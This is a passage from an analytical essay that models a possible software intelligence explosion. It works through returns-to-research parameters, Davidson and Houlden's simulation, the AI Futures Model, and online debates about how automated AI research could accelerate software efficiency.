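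Ignoring the growth of computing power for experiments can also inflate the estimate of λ. Suppose the true exponent on researchers is 0.6, the exponent on experimental compute is 0.4, and compute grows twice as fast as the number of researchers. A fit that omits compute will yield an exponent of 1.4 on researchers (0.6 + 2 × 0.4). Once the supply of chips stops growing, only the 0.6 is left. With β at 1.01, r would then be about 0.59 instead of 1.39, so the fit would forecast accelerating progress when progress would slow.

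A poor count of researchers has a similar effect. Ho and Whitfill measure research labour by counting the people who publish papers in a field. If useful effort grew twice as fast as the number of authors, perhaps because ideas came in from neighbouring fields, the estimated λ would be twice its true value. The estimated r would also be twice its true value, if the measure of efficiency were right.

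Chan and colleagues' figure of 17 months is best read as an example of the equation's result for one pair of exponents. The same r with a more conventional λ gives 32 months, and the data they cite do not strongly favour the faster pair.

### How little separates the two sides

Close to the threshold, the sign of λ − β has almost no practical importance. If λ = 0.6 and r = 1.05, then β is about 0.571 and ε is about 0.029, and the pace of progress increases by a factor of 1.93 as efficiency improves by a factor of ten billion. At r = 0.95, the pace falls to 0.48 of its starting value over the same range.

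If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the whole ten-billionfold improvement takes about 9 years at r = 1.05, 12.5 years at r = 1 and 18 years at r = 0.95. These differences are real, but too small to describe the first case as an explosion and the last as a standstill. By the strict definition, r = 1.05 still produces a software intelligence explosion, and its equation reaches infinity after about 19 years.

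It would also be very hard to tell whether r was above or below 1. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, progress would be about 7 percent faster at r = 1.05 and about 7 percent slower at r = 0.95. METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and measurements this imprecise could not detect a 7 percent change. Historical estimates of r are also too imprecise. The standard error for Stockfish, for example, is 0.15, which is larger than the gap between 0.95 and 1.05.

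Knowing how much software must improve before acceleration becomes dramatic is more useful than knowing only whether r exceeds 1. For the pace to increase tenfold, efficiency must improve by 1/ε = r/(λ(r − 1)) orders of magnitude.

| r | Orders of magnitude for a tenfold pace, λ = 1 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 21 | 35 | 70 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 18 | 37 |
| 1.2 | 6 | 10 | 20 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
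| 2 | 2 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 5 |

Training efficiency has improved 700-fold since GPT-2, a gain of a little under three orders of magnitude that took seven years. At λ = 0.6 and r = 1.05, a tenfold acceleration would require about twelve times as many orders of magnitude. It is doubtful that so much improvement is physically possible. At r = 2, the same acceleration would require only slightly more than the gain since GPT-2.

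The table also shows diminishing benefits from a higher r. Raising r from 1.05 to 1.2 removes 25 of the 35 orders of magnitude in the middle column, whereas raising it from 2 to 3 removes less than one. Even if improvements never got harder to find (β = 0), reaching a tenfold pace at λ = 0.6 would still take 1.7 orders of magnitude.

### Why an equation that reaches infinity can still be useful

Ord doubts that anyone working on these models believes capability will actually become infinite. Chan and colleagues say it cannot, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware can operate only so fast. They add that economists have checked these equations mainly against growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates in an intelligence explosion.

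The doubling times in their own example show roughly when the equation starts to become doubtful. The first five are 4.5, 3.4, 2.6, 2.0 and 1.5 months. A large training run can already take three months or more, so the third doubling would require a way to improve systems with shorter runs or none. The twentieth doubling would take about 19 hours and the fiftieth about 21 seconds. No research project could finish an experiment, learn from it and put a better system to work in 21 seconds, so the equation must have failed by then.

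A growth model that fails by the fiftieth doubling can still be accurate for the first eight. Exponential models also fail eventually, since a population that doubles at regular intervals would outgrow any habitat, but biologists still use them for the early part of the process. Ord points out that the early part of an S-shaped curve, which levels off at some maximum, can look almost exactly like an exponential because the crowding that stops growth is negligible at first. Similarly, a process with a ceiling could follow a hyperbola for a while. The hyperbola would probably stop fitting sooner than an exponential would, but it might cover just as large a range of capability because it climbs so fast near the end.

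A hyperbola is worth using only if it differs from simpler curves before it breaks down. In Chan and colleagues' example, the hyperbola raises efficiency about 370-fold by 17.1 months, whereas an exponential with the same first doubling raises it about 14-fold. At half that time, 8.55 months, the figures are about 4.6-fold and 3.7-fold. The model therefore makes a distinctive prediction only if the equation holds for most of the period before the asymptote, and the objections about sequential work and experiment time are strongest late in that period.

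The condition r > 1 must also end. A fixed set of chips performs a limited number of operations per second, and any useful task needs at least some operations, so the chips' useful output has a maximum. At that maximum, the growth rate is zero even though the automated workforce is larger than ever. Before then, the growth rate must fall as A rises, which means r < 1 when automation is full and compute is fixed. If r starts above 1, the exponents therefore cannot stay constant forever. Either β rises as the remaining improvements get scarcer, or λ falls.

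How soon r falls to 1 can matter more than its starting value. With Chan and colleagues' exponents, r starts at 1.39. If β rises by 0.05 with each tenfold gain in efficiency, r falls to 1 after efficiency has grown by 7.8 orders of magnitude, and the pace of progress peaks at 33 times its starting value. If β rises by 0.2 instead, r reaches 1 after about two orders of magnitude, and the pace peaks at only 2.4 times its starting value. The initial doubling time is 4.5 months in both cases, and neither path ever reaches infinity.

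## The temporary speedup when the condition fails

If r is below 1, progress starts slowing as soon as AI systems have taken over all the research, but it may start from a very high speed. A company that replaced thousands of researchers with the equivalent of millions would immediately multiply its research input, and a low r would reduce that gain only gradually. Ord counts such a process as recursive self-improvement even if "the gains quickly fizzle out". The basic model shows how much software improves before that happens.

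### How large the burst is and how long it lasts

Suppose automation multiplies research input by J overnight. Software efficiency hasn't changed yet, so the pace of progress jumps by the factor

S = J^λ

which is called the initial speedup. Let g_old be the growth rate of efficiency just before automation. The growth rate just afterwards, g₀, is S times g_old, and it then falls in proportion to A^(−δ), where δ is β − λ as before. The pace is back at its old level once A^δ has grown by a factor of S. By then, the number of times A has doubled is

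(log₂ S)/(β − λ) = [r/(1 − r)] log₂ J

The right-hand side can be understood as a reserve running down. Keeping the pace steady takes 1/r doublings of research input for every doubling of A, but the loop supplies only one. The shortfall comes out of the log₂ J doublings of input that automation provided at the start. If J is 32, that reserve is five doublings. Each doubling of A uses a quarter of a doubling from the reserve at r = 0.8 and a full doubling at r = 0.5, so the reserve lasts for 20 doublings of A in the first case and five in the second.

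The length of the burst follows from the closed-form solution, in which the reciprocal of the growth rate rises at the constant speed δ. It has to rise from 1/(S g_old) to 1/g_old, which takes

(1 − 1/S)/((β − λ) g_old)

In the next table, λ is 0.6, so a 32-fold increase in research input gives an initial speedup of 8. Before automation, efficiency doubled every 4.5 months.

| r | Doublings during the burst | Gain in efficiency | Length of the burst | Doublings at the old pace in the same time |
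|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 4-fold | 4 months | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 32-fold | 9.5 months | 2.1 |
| 0.7 | 11.7 | 3,300-fold | 22 months | 4.9 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 1 million-fold | 38 months | 8.4 |
| 0.9 | 45 | 35 trillion-fold | 7 years | 18.9 |

The average speedup over the burst is about 2.4 in every row. The number of doublings and the length of the burst are both inversely proportional to δ, so their ratio depends only on the initial speedup:

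average speedup = ln S/(1 − 1/S)

A higher r makes the burst longer without making it faster on average. An initial speedup of 2 would average 1.4 over the burst, and an initial speedup of 32 would average 3.6.

Progress early in the burst is faster than these averages. For S = 8, half of the doublings occur in the first 26 percent of the burst, whatever the value of r. At r = 0.8, the first doubling takes 18 days, and 11 doublings occur in the first year, which would have taken more than four years at the old pace.

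*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) also uses a median initial speedup of 8. But a J of 32 looks low, since going from thousands of researchers to millions suggests a J closer to 1,000. If λ stayed at 0.6 over such a large increase, there would be twice as many doublings at every r, though the burst would last only about 12 percent longer.

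### What the comparison with the old pace assumes

The last column of the table assumes that people could have kept up the old pace without automation. At r = 0.8, research input would have had to double every 3.6 months, growing about 1,500-fold over the 38 months of the burst, which is faster than any company could hire.

With a research staff of constant size, efficiency would double only 3.2 times over the same 38 months, compared with 20 times with automation. At r = 0.5, the constant staff would double it 1.2 times in 9.5 months, compared with five times with automation. The burst therefore adds more than it appears to in the table if research input was about to stop growing anyway.

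After the burst, progress keeps slowing and eventually falls below the old pace, so a rival that somehow maintained the old pace would catch up. In the example, catching up would take about three years at r = 0.5 and 12 years at r = 0.8.

### When compute keeps growing

So far, the stock of chips has stayed fixed. Now suppose it grows at a steady rate n that does not depend on progress in software, perhaps because a company is carrying out a construction plan it has already paid for. Research input, cA, then grows even when A does not. Below the threshold, the growth rate of A settles where the extra chips exactly offset the rising difficulty:

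λn = (β − λ)g, so g = [r/(1 − r)] n

The formula adds up repeated rounds of the loop. One percent more compute provides 1 percent more research input, which in the long run raises efficiency by r percent. That gain provides another r percent of research input, which raises efficiency by r² percent, and so on. The sum r + r² + r³ + … is r/(1 − r) when r is below 1. A human research staff growing at the rate n would raise efficiency at a rate of only r times n, so automation multiplies long-run growth by 1/(1 − r), which is 2 at r = 0.5 and 5 at r = 0.8.

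If compute doubles every year, efficiency in the long run doubles once a year at r = 0.5, four times a year at r = 0.8 and nine times a year at r = 0.9. Four doublings a year is one every three months, which is faster than the old pace in the example, so at r = 0.8 the pace would never fall back to its old level, whereas at r = 0.5 it would fall below that level. The adjustment is slow. With λ at 0.6, the reciprocal of the growth rate covers half of the remaining distance to its long-run value every 20 months.

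Davidson made the same calculation for r = 0.5 in the online discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, after a reader objected that compute would probably keep growing two- to fourfold a year. He had assumed that growth in compute directly contributes about half a year of AI progress per year. At r = 0.5, each doubling of compute also leads to about one doubling of software, so the contribution rises to a full year.

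The same sum has no finite value when r is 1 or more. A company just below the threshold could therefore see its software improve many times faster than its chip supply grew. It would have trouble distinguishing this from self-sustaining acceleration until the chip supply stopped growing.

### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

The initial speedup, the remaining room for improvement and r are all too uncertain for a single worked example to be reliable, so Davidson and Houlden drew many combinations of values at random and calculated the path of software progress for each. They define full automation as replacing every researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Research labour then rises 900-fold, while compute stays fixed.

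The algorithm works one doubling of software at a time. It adds the length of the current doubling to the clock, then calculates the length of the next one:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

Here p is the exponent on research labour when the compute for experiments is fixed, so it corresponds to λ in the basic model, and r is p/β. The factor is 2^(β − λ) in different notation. After each doubling, the algorithm subtracts a fixed amount from r, chosen so that r is zero when software reaches its upper limit.

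Davidson and Houlden measure software by how much parallel research labour it provides, and count an increase in capability as some number of extra copies. They assume software has recently doubled every three months on this measure. With an initial speedup of 8, the first doubling after automation takes about 11 days.

| Quantity | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speedup | 2 | 8 | 32 |
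| r at full automation | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Exponent on research labour (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Remaining gains in efficiency, in orders of magnitude | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The simulation draws the first three from log-uniform distributions, so an initial speedup between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 4 and 8. It draws the remaining gains uniformly from their range.

Davidson and Houlden used several rough methods to estimate the initial speedup. Five AI researchers, asked directly, gave answers that imply a tenfold speedup in software progress. When they estimated the separate sources of the gain, their answers implied 28-fold. In the model, having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by only 2.8, because the extra copies duplicate each other's work, while having them think 30 times as fast multiplies it by 5.5, for a total speedup of about 15-fold. If the whole 900-fold increase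 came from extra copies, S = J^λ with λ = 0.3 would give 7.7. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8 to be conservative, partly because weaker AI systems may already have found the easier improvements.

Davidson and Houlden derive their median for r by adjusting Erdil and colleagues' estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. They double this to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces more capable systems, and raise it to about 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run. They then lower it to 3 because compute for experiments will stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers will no longer find the easy gains that each new scale of hardware has offered. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 because returns will get worse before full automation arrives. The final figure is close to the first only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel. Slightly different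 guesses for these adjustments could easily have put the median below 1.

### What the simulation finds

Davidson and Houlden compare software progress after automation with the recent pace of overall AI progress, half of which they attribute to growing compute. Achieving three years of AI progress through software alone therefore requires six years' worth of software progress, or 24 doublings. For scale, they note that GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, came three years after GPT-2.

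| AI progress at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

They round the one-year figures to 60 and 20 percent, and advise against taking more than one significant figure seriously.

In the online discussion, the researcher Lukas Finnveden worked out where these percentages come from. If r stayed at exactly 1, software would need to improve six times as fast as before to deliver three years of AI progress in one year. The median initial speedup is somewhat above 6 and the median r is somewhat above 1, so the chance of this happening is somewhat better than even. Finnveden found that r matters more than the initial speedup, and that three years of progress in one is very unlikely if r is well below 1.

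Given the range for r, about 42 percent of the simulated cases start below the threshold. The next table shows how many years of AI progress the first year after automation would bring in such cases. It uses the doubling-time rule, with p at its median and r held constant.

| r | Initial speedup of 2 | Initial speedup of 8 | Initial speedup of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
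| 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 7.5 |

An initial speedup of 2 produces less than a normal year's progress in all four cases. Even without any slowdown, it would only make up for compute no longer growing. At the median speedup of 8, an r of 0.9 is just enough for three years of progress in one year, and at a speedup of 32, an r of 0.8 is more than enough. The 57 percent figure therefore includes cases in which software progress never accelerates after the initial jump, so it is not an estimate of the chance that r exceeds 1.

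The full algorithm also lowers r as software improves, which reduces all of these figures. At r = 0.6 and a speedup of 8, the first year brings 1.4 or 1.5 years of progress instead of 1.6. The reduction is larger where software improves more during the year, as at the bottom right of the table.

### The upper limit on efficiency

Ten years of progress in one may be more than software can deliver on fixed chips. Finnveden found that removing the upper limit raises the chance of this outcome from about 20 to about 60 percent. Setting r to 3.6 while keeping the limit also raises it to about 60 percent. An r that is too low or a limit that is too close can prevent the outcome, and either obstacle alone leaves roughly a 60 percent chance of success. If r stayed constant until software reached the limit, the chance would be 33 percent, close to 0.6 × 0.6. The gradual fall in r lowers it the rest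 of the way to about 20 percent.

Davidson and Houlden estimate the limit in two steps. They first suppose that training the automated researcher takes about 10^28 computational operations, whereas a human brain performs about 10^24 in 30 years of learning. Matching human learning would then be a gain of four orders of magnitude, which they widen to a range of two to six. They then guess how far a system could surpass human learning, allowing, for example, a factor of 10 to 100,000 because people live too briefly to take in enough data, and a factor of 3 to 300 for better teaching material. Their guesses add up to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude, but they lower the top figure to 10, partly because they may have counted some gains twice.

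In the algorithm, r falls linearly with each order of magnitude of improvement. If it starts above 1, it reaches 1 after software has covered a fraction 1 − 1/r of the distance to the limit, where r is the starting value. With the median starting value of 1.2, this happens a sixth of the way there, after fewer than two of the 11 orders of magnitude. The pace peaks at only about 15 to 30 percent above its level just after automation, depending on how one converts the remaining room into doublings. The median case is thus mostly a one-off jump, followed by a short, mild acceleration and then a slowdown, which is more like the temporary speedup below the threshold than like hyperbolic growth.

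A limit also shortens the burst when r is below 1 from the start, especially when r is close to 1. In the earlier example with J = 32, the 45 doublings at r = 0.9 amount to 13.5 orders of magnitude, which may be more than remain before the limit. If 11 orders of magnitude remain and r falls linearly, a burst starting at r = 0.8 produces about 10.5 doublings in 17 months instead of 20 in 38. The limit has little effect on a burst starting at r = 0.5, which produces 4.4 doublings in eight months instead of five in 9.5.

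The straight line is a convenient assumption with no direct evidence behind it. Davidson and Houlden accept that returns could worsen much sooner, for instance if large gains need experiments too big for the available chips. They also accept that returns might not worsen until software is within an order of magnitude of the limit. In the discussion, Davidson thought the model might be too aggressive on this point. If r is 4 at the moment of automation, the model keeps it above 1 for three-quarters of the distance to the limit, but even a starting value that high would be weak evidence that r stays above 1 for most of the way to a distant limit.

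### When automation is gradual

Both the burst formula and the main simulation start with a sudden jump, although companies are automating research step by step. In the basic model, the pace falls back to its old level at the same value of A however long the transition takes, because that value depends only on the number of chips, the difficulty of further progress and the old pace. Slower automation therefore moves part of the burst to the years before full automation and leaves fewer doublings for afterwards.

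In a variant of Davidson and Houlden's simulation, AI systems at first raise the pace of software progress by 10 percent. Over five years, as compute expands 4,096-fold, this boost grows to its full value, a multiplier of between 2 and 32. The chance of three years of progress in one year is 59 percent, compared with 56 percent in the comparison run. The chance of ten years of progress in one year is 32 percent, compared with 17 percent.

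The variant with gradual automation produces a more dramatic explosion than the main simulation, but Davidson and Houlden presume that this is because they changed the parameter values. The variant starts at an earlier date, when more easy improvements are left, so they raised the median r from 1.2 to 1.7 and the median distance to the limit from 11 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson later explained that with the original values, the variant gives slower progress than the main simulation, so gradual automation itself does not make an explosion more dramatic. Another variant, which allows for the time needed to train each new system, barely changes the results.

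### Guesswork in a formal model

One reader in the online discussion objected that the model was "far more detailed than its inputs are known". The reader thought that a long paper with a random simulation and standard economic models would lead people to overestimate the evidence behind the forecast, though they did not dispute the equations. They found no argument in the paper for why better teaching material should improve learning at most 300-fold, rather than 3,000-fold or 3 million-fold, and the known laws of physics hardly restrict the answer.

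Davidson replied that the model consists of four lines of code and that the paper is long because estimating the inputs takes space. He argued that writing the assumptions down precisely lets others see what follows from them and substitute their own, as Finnveden had done. He also pointed to the paper's description of itself as a "back-of-the-envelope calculation". But he agreed that the estimate of the upper limit was especially speculative and that he had probably understated its uncertainty. He removed the word "exactly" from a sentence on how dramatic the explosion would be, and added warnings about guesswork.

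The discussion also exposed an arithmetic error. The paper had put the possible gains beyond human learning at up to 12 orders of magnitude, but Finnveden pointed out that the listed factors added up to 14. Davidson corrected the sum but kept the range used in the simulation, which stopped at 10. An outsider could find the mistake because the guesses were written out one by one, which supports Davidson's case for formality. But the correction didn't change the forecast, because the range came from judgement rather than from the sum, and this supports the critic's case.

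Davidson then reran the simulation with the high end raised from 10 orders of magnitude to 16. The chance of three years of progress in one year barely changed, while the chance of ten years in one rose from about 15% to about 25%. The objection about the limit is therefore serious for the ten-year figure but fairly minor for the three-year one, which depends mainly on r and the initial speedup.

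The evidence for those two inputs is weak. Much of the evidence for the initial speedup consists of a few researchers' guesses about a situation none of them has experienced. The essay *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that experts disagree about r because they lack strong evidence, and that empirical work so far has relied on flawed data and models. The simulation is more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for its percentages. A large initial speedup can produce several years of progress in one year even if r is somewhat below 1, but ten years of progress in one year requires r to stay high and the limit to be distant.

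## Turning software efficiency into research labour

The calculations so far have assumed that doubling software efficiency doubles research labour. Davidson and Houlden could not assume this, because their best data measured the cost of training AI systems rather than how much research the trained systems could do. Their correction for this mismatch doubled their estimate of r and was the largest of their five adjustments.

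### The conversion exponent

Suppose that each doubling of A provides η doublings of research labour. The number η is the conversion exponent, and E = cA becomes

E = cA^η

Putting this into the idea production function gives

(dA/dt)/A = θ A^(−β) (cA^η)^λ = θ c^λ A^(λη−β)

Progress now accelerates if λη > β, or equivalently if r > 1/η. The basic condition, r > 1, is the case where η is 1. If η is 0.8, r must exceed 1.25, so an r of 1.2 is no longer enough. In every row of the next table, λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, which makes r 1.2, and the first doubling of A takes six months.

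| η | r needed for acceleration | Change in growth rate with each doubling of A | Time for the first 10 doublings of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | −13% | 10.1 years |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | −1.4% | 5.3 years |
| 1 | 1 | +7% | 3.7 years |
| 1.3 | 0.77 | +21% | 2.4 years |
| 2 | 0.5 | +62% | 1.3 years |

Serious guesses about η cover this whole range. Nobody has measured it for fully automated research, and older fields offer no comparison because better crops and drugs did not make the researchers who developed them more productive.

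### Cheaper running and cheaper training

The value of η depends on what A measures. If A is the efficiency of running a given AI system, η is 1 by arithmetic. Chan and colleagues estimate the size of an automated workforce by counting tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours, and Chan and colleagues treat each run as one researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run about 20 million automated researchers, though they allow for a tenfold error in either direction. If new software halved the computation needed for each token, the same chips would support 40 million.

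This is one of two pure cases in their supplement. In the other, all software improvements make training more efficient, so the company gets a more capable system instead of more copies. E = cA would hold there only if a hundredfold gain in training efficiency made each new system worth a hundred of the old ones, which the definition of training efficiency does not guarantee.

However, the computation needed to train a model is linked to the computation needed to run it. Davidson and Houlden use a result from DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" paper on the best way to use a fixed amount of training computation. The computation a language model uses for each token is roughly proportional to its number of parameters, the adjustable values inside it. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of data, and the paper found that developers should increase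 the two in equal proportion. With four times the training computation, a developer should therefore train a model with twice as many parameters on twice the data, and that model needs twice as much computation per token to run. In general, the computation needed per token rises with the square root of training computation.

Suppose that a new method reaches the same performance with half the parameters. The smaller model needs half the data, so training it takes a quarter of the computation and running it takes half. Training efficiency has doubled twice and running efficiency once, so η is 0.5 if A measures training efficiency. Other improvements reduce the computation for training and running by similar proportions, which makes η about 1. If a company used better training methods only to run more copies of equally capable systems, η would therefore lie between 0.5 and 1.

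A company would probably prefer to train a more capable system. When training efficiency doubles, it can train a model as capable as one that would previously have taken twice the computation. On the old software, a model that capable would also have been about 41 percent larger and needed correspondingly more computation to run. Avoiding that extra running computation is worth half a doubling of research labour. The rest of η depends on how much more research the better model does with the same running computation, which is much harder to estimate.

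### Correcting the estimates of r

Existing estimates of r for AI research use training efficiency, so they need a correction before anyone compares them with 1. Chan and colleagues say it is unknown whether returns to research are similar for training models and for running them. They want a measure that combines the two, but nobody has worked out how to weigh one against the other.

There are two equivalent ways to make the correction: comparing an unchanged r with 1/η, or measuring software by the research labour it supplies. In the second, if a doubling of research input yields r doublings of training efficiency, and each of those yields η doublings of labour, the result is ηr doublings of labour, and the threshold condition is ηr > 1. Using both methods at once would count η twice.

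Davidson and Houlden measure software by labour, so their adjusted r is ηr in the notation used here. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that doubling training efficiency is worth about 1.7 doublings of the number of copies, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden give more weight to the experiments and settle on 2. The table applies several values of η to their starting point, an r of 1.4 for computer vision.

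| Assumed effect of doubling training efficiency | η | ηr |
|---|---|---|
| More copies, entirely from smaller models | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| More copies, with equal savings in training and running | 1 | 1.4 |
| Gain suggested by small machine-learning experiments | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Davidson and Houlden's choice | 2 | 2.8 |
| Gain suggested by studies of human productivity | 2.5 | 3.5 |

Their other four adjustments lower 2.8 to the final median of 1.2. Each adjustment scales the estimate proportionally, including the last, which removes about 30 percent, so the final median is proportional to η. It would be 0.6 at η = 1 and about 1.02 at η = 1.7. The evidence they trust more therefore puts the median almost exactly at the threshold, and it rises clearly above the threshold only because they move η partway towards the studies of people.

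In an appendix to their paper, Davidson and Houlden check whether acceleration is likely without any gains in capability. They lower the value from 1.4 to about 1 to convert training efficiency into running efficiency. They then raise it to between 1 and 2 to account for methods that reduce the compute needed to run finished models, such as training a small model to imitate a large one or removing parameters that contribute little. They conclude that a value above 1 is still fairly likely.

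But the appendix omits three reductions included in the main text, for fixed experimental compute, fixed hardware scale and worsening returns. None of these applies only to gains in capability. Together they lower the main estimate from 4 to 1.2, and the same proportional cut would lower the appendix's range to between 0.3 and 0.6. If the same reductions are applied to both estimates, extra copies of AI researchers are not enough for acceleration in the median case unless the researchers also become more capable.

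### Better judgement instead of more copies

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) treats capability more directly, focusing on research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The group expects better taste to drive most of any software intelligence explosion. A company with fixed compute can run only so many experiments, so faster coding helps less and less, whereas better taste gets more out of each experiment.

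The model multiplies taste by the rate at which the company gets through experiments to obtain research effort. If this rate stays constant and each doubling of software efficiency brings m doublings of taste, then

(dA/dt)/A is proportional to A^(m−β)

Progress accelerates if m > β, which the AI Futures Project calls a "taste-only singularity". This is the condition λη > β with m in place of λη. Doubling taste doubles the pace of research, so the model need not convert better judgement into a number of copies and then adjust for duplicated work among them. The model measures software by training efficiency. This avoids the mismatch with the data on r but requires an estimate of m.

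The model bases its scale for taste on differences between people, assigning the median researcher a taste of 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations higher, a taste of 3.7. Each standard deviation therefore multiplies taste by about 1.5. If β were 0.5, a doubling of software efficiency would have to improve the AI system's taste by at least 0.82 standard deviations for progress to accelerate. With the parameter values chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, a taste-only singularity has a 38 percent chance.

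The human scale is doubtful far above the human range. A researcher nine standard deviations above the median would have about 50 times the median taste, and nobody knows whether research ideas can be that much better. A survey with 12 respondents gives limited support for the pattern within the human range. The developers cap taste, so its growth eventually slows.

*On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, a comment in an online discussion of software-driven growth, argues that the limit on research taste is far away. The very best researchers may have ten times the taste of those at the 90th percentile, despite having almost the same brain size and amount of experience. If such small differences matter so much, systems that differ more from human brains should be able to have much better taste. This is a reasonable argument about how far taste could improve, but it provides little evidence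 about m, because a company has to find each improvement through research, and the variation among people does not show how much research that would take.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Model for being too sensitive to uncertain inputs. One parameter, which governs how quickly the length of tasks that AI systems can complete will grow, could move the date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. METR's model has fewer numbers to guess, but it does not separate taste from software engineering, so it cannot show whether better taste alone would sustain acceleration.

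### How many researchers a better one is worth

The main reason to expect η above 1 is that a gain in capability could add much more to research labour than a proportional increase in copies. Chan and colleagues point out that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius.

A reader of Davidson and Houlden's paper questioned whether capability can be expressed as a number of copies at all. The reader argued that a few months into an intelligence explosion, the best AI researchers might make advances in a month that no number of people could match. Davidson agreed that most progress would probably come from more capable researchers, partly because the company would already have many copies. He defended the conversion as a chain of small steps. If raising researchers' ability by one standard deviation speeds up progress by 50%, and tripling their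 number does the same, the model counts each further standard deviation as another tripling.

After ten such steps, progress is 58 times faster and the modelled number of researchers is 59,000 times larger. Davidson accepted that adding that many ordinary researchers would not speed up progress this much. The large number does not matter if the tenth gain in ability helps as much as the first, because the unrealistic count and the unrealistic returns to extra copies then cancel out. If gains in ability become less useful above the human range, the model overstates η.

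Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency, so on fixed chips it grows only through better software. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt speculates that a tenfold increase could provide three times as many copies of an AI system, each running 1.25 times as fast, and a 20-fold improvement in its rank among human professionals. A system equal to the 1,000th best software engineer would become equal to the 50th best.

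If a researcher working 1.25 times as fast counts as 1.25 researchers, the extra copies and speed increase research labour 3.75-fold, which alone gives an η of only 0.57. For η to be 1, the improvement in rank would have to make each system worth about 2.7 of its predecessors. An η of 2, which Davidson and Houlden assume, would require each to be worth about 27. The figure of 2.7 seems easy to believe. The figure of 27 might be right for research that depends on a few exceptional insights, but it is a lot to expect from a higher rank in routine engineering.

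Greenblatt has also estimated the exponent itself, raising his best guess from about 1.0 to about 1.3 in a reply to *On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, because improving taste may add more labour than reducing the compute each copy needs. He measures labour by the equivalent speed-up of the same researchers, and he assumes that doubling the number of researchers is equivalent to only a 1.6-fold speed-up. An exponent of 1.3 in his units corresponds to about 1.9 when labour is measured in copies, which is close to Davidson and Houlden's figure. Combining his 1.3 with a λ that applies to numbers of copies would therefore understate the feedback.

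There are also reasons to expect a lower η. Davidson and Houlden assume that each doubling of effective compute will keep improving capabilities as much as it has in recent years. They call this "arguably an aggressive assumption", since companies may have to use a lot of compute to produce good training data. Research taste may also depend on experience with experiments, and old experience becomes less useful as a field moves on. Better software would then improve taste more slowly if fixed compute limited new experience.

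Davidson's median assumptions imply that a tenfold increase in effective compute makes researchers' progress four times as fast. He also checked the size of this capability gain using a survey of AI researchers and Greenblatt's estimates, and got only 2.2 times. The lower figure may leave out part of the benefit, because Greenblatt assumes that some of the added compute goes to copies and speed. Davidson also doubted it because, with his other assumptions, it implied that doubling effective training compute would help research less than running twice as many copies. But if 2.2 is right, the median for ηr falls below 1.

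## Limits on how many researchers can work in parallel

Extra copies of an AI researcher speed up progress only if they can do useful work in parallel with the others. The basic model represents this with a single number, the parallelism exponent λ. A lower λ makes the threshold harder to reach, but as long as λ is above zero, a large enough workforce can still achieve any pace of progress. Trammell (2026) rejects that implication in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* and argues that without it, r > 1 may not be enough for sustained acceleration.

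### The cost of a lower λ

If β stays the same, r falls in proportion to λ. The table compares three values of λ at β = 0.5. It assumes that software efficiency doubled every 4.5 months before automation, and that automation then multiplies research input by 1,000 (J in the earlier notation).

| | λ = 1 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns parameter, r | 2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Effect on pace of doubling the researchers | 2 times | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
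| Initial speedup, J^λ | 1,000 | 63 | 8 |
| First doubling after automation | 2.8 hours | 2.1 days | 18.5 days |
| Each doubling, relative to the last | 71% | 93% | 115% |
| Time for the first 10 doublings | 9 hours | 16 days | 1 year |

Progress accelerates only if λ is above 0.5. The last column is below this threshold, although progress there still starts out eight times as fast as before. The middle column has a much larger initial jump, but only mild acceleration afterward.

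The times in the first two columns are hard to believe because a single large training run can already take three months. Even λ = 0.6, which looks like a substantial penalty when a company doubles its staff, gives implausible results when the staff grows a thousandfold.

### Faster thinking and more copies

In the basic model, doubling the number of researchers has the same effect as doubling their thinking speed, because both double research input. But a faster researcher finishes each step sooner and can use the result in the next one. Two researchers at ordinary speed can work on a task in parallel only if its parts don't depend on each other, and they may both pursue the same idea.

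Davidson and Houlden therefore use an exponent of 0.5 for thinking speed and 0.3 for the number of copies. Both figures include the same deduction for fixed experimental compute, and the figure for copies includes a further deduction for working in parallel. If speed accounts for a share s of the doublings of research labour, the combined exponent is

0.3 + 0.2s

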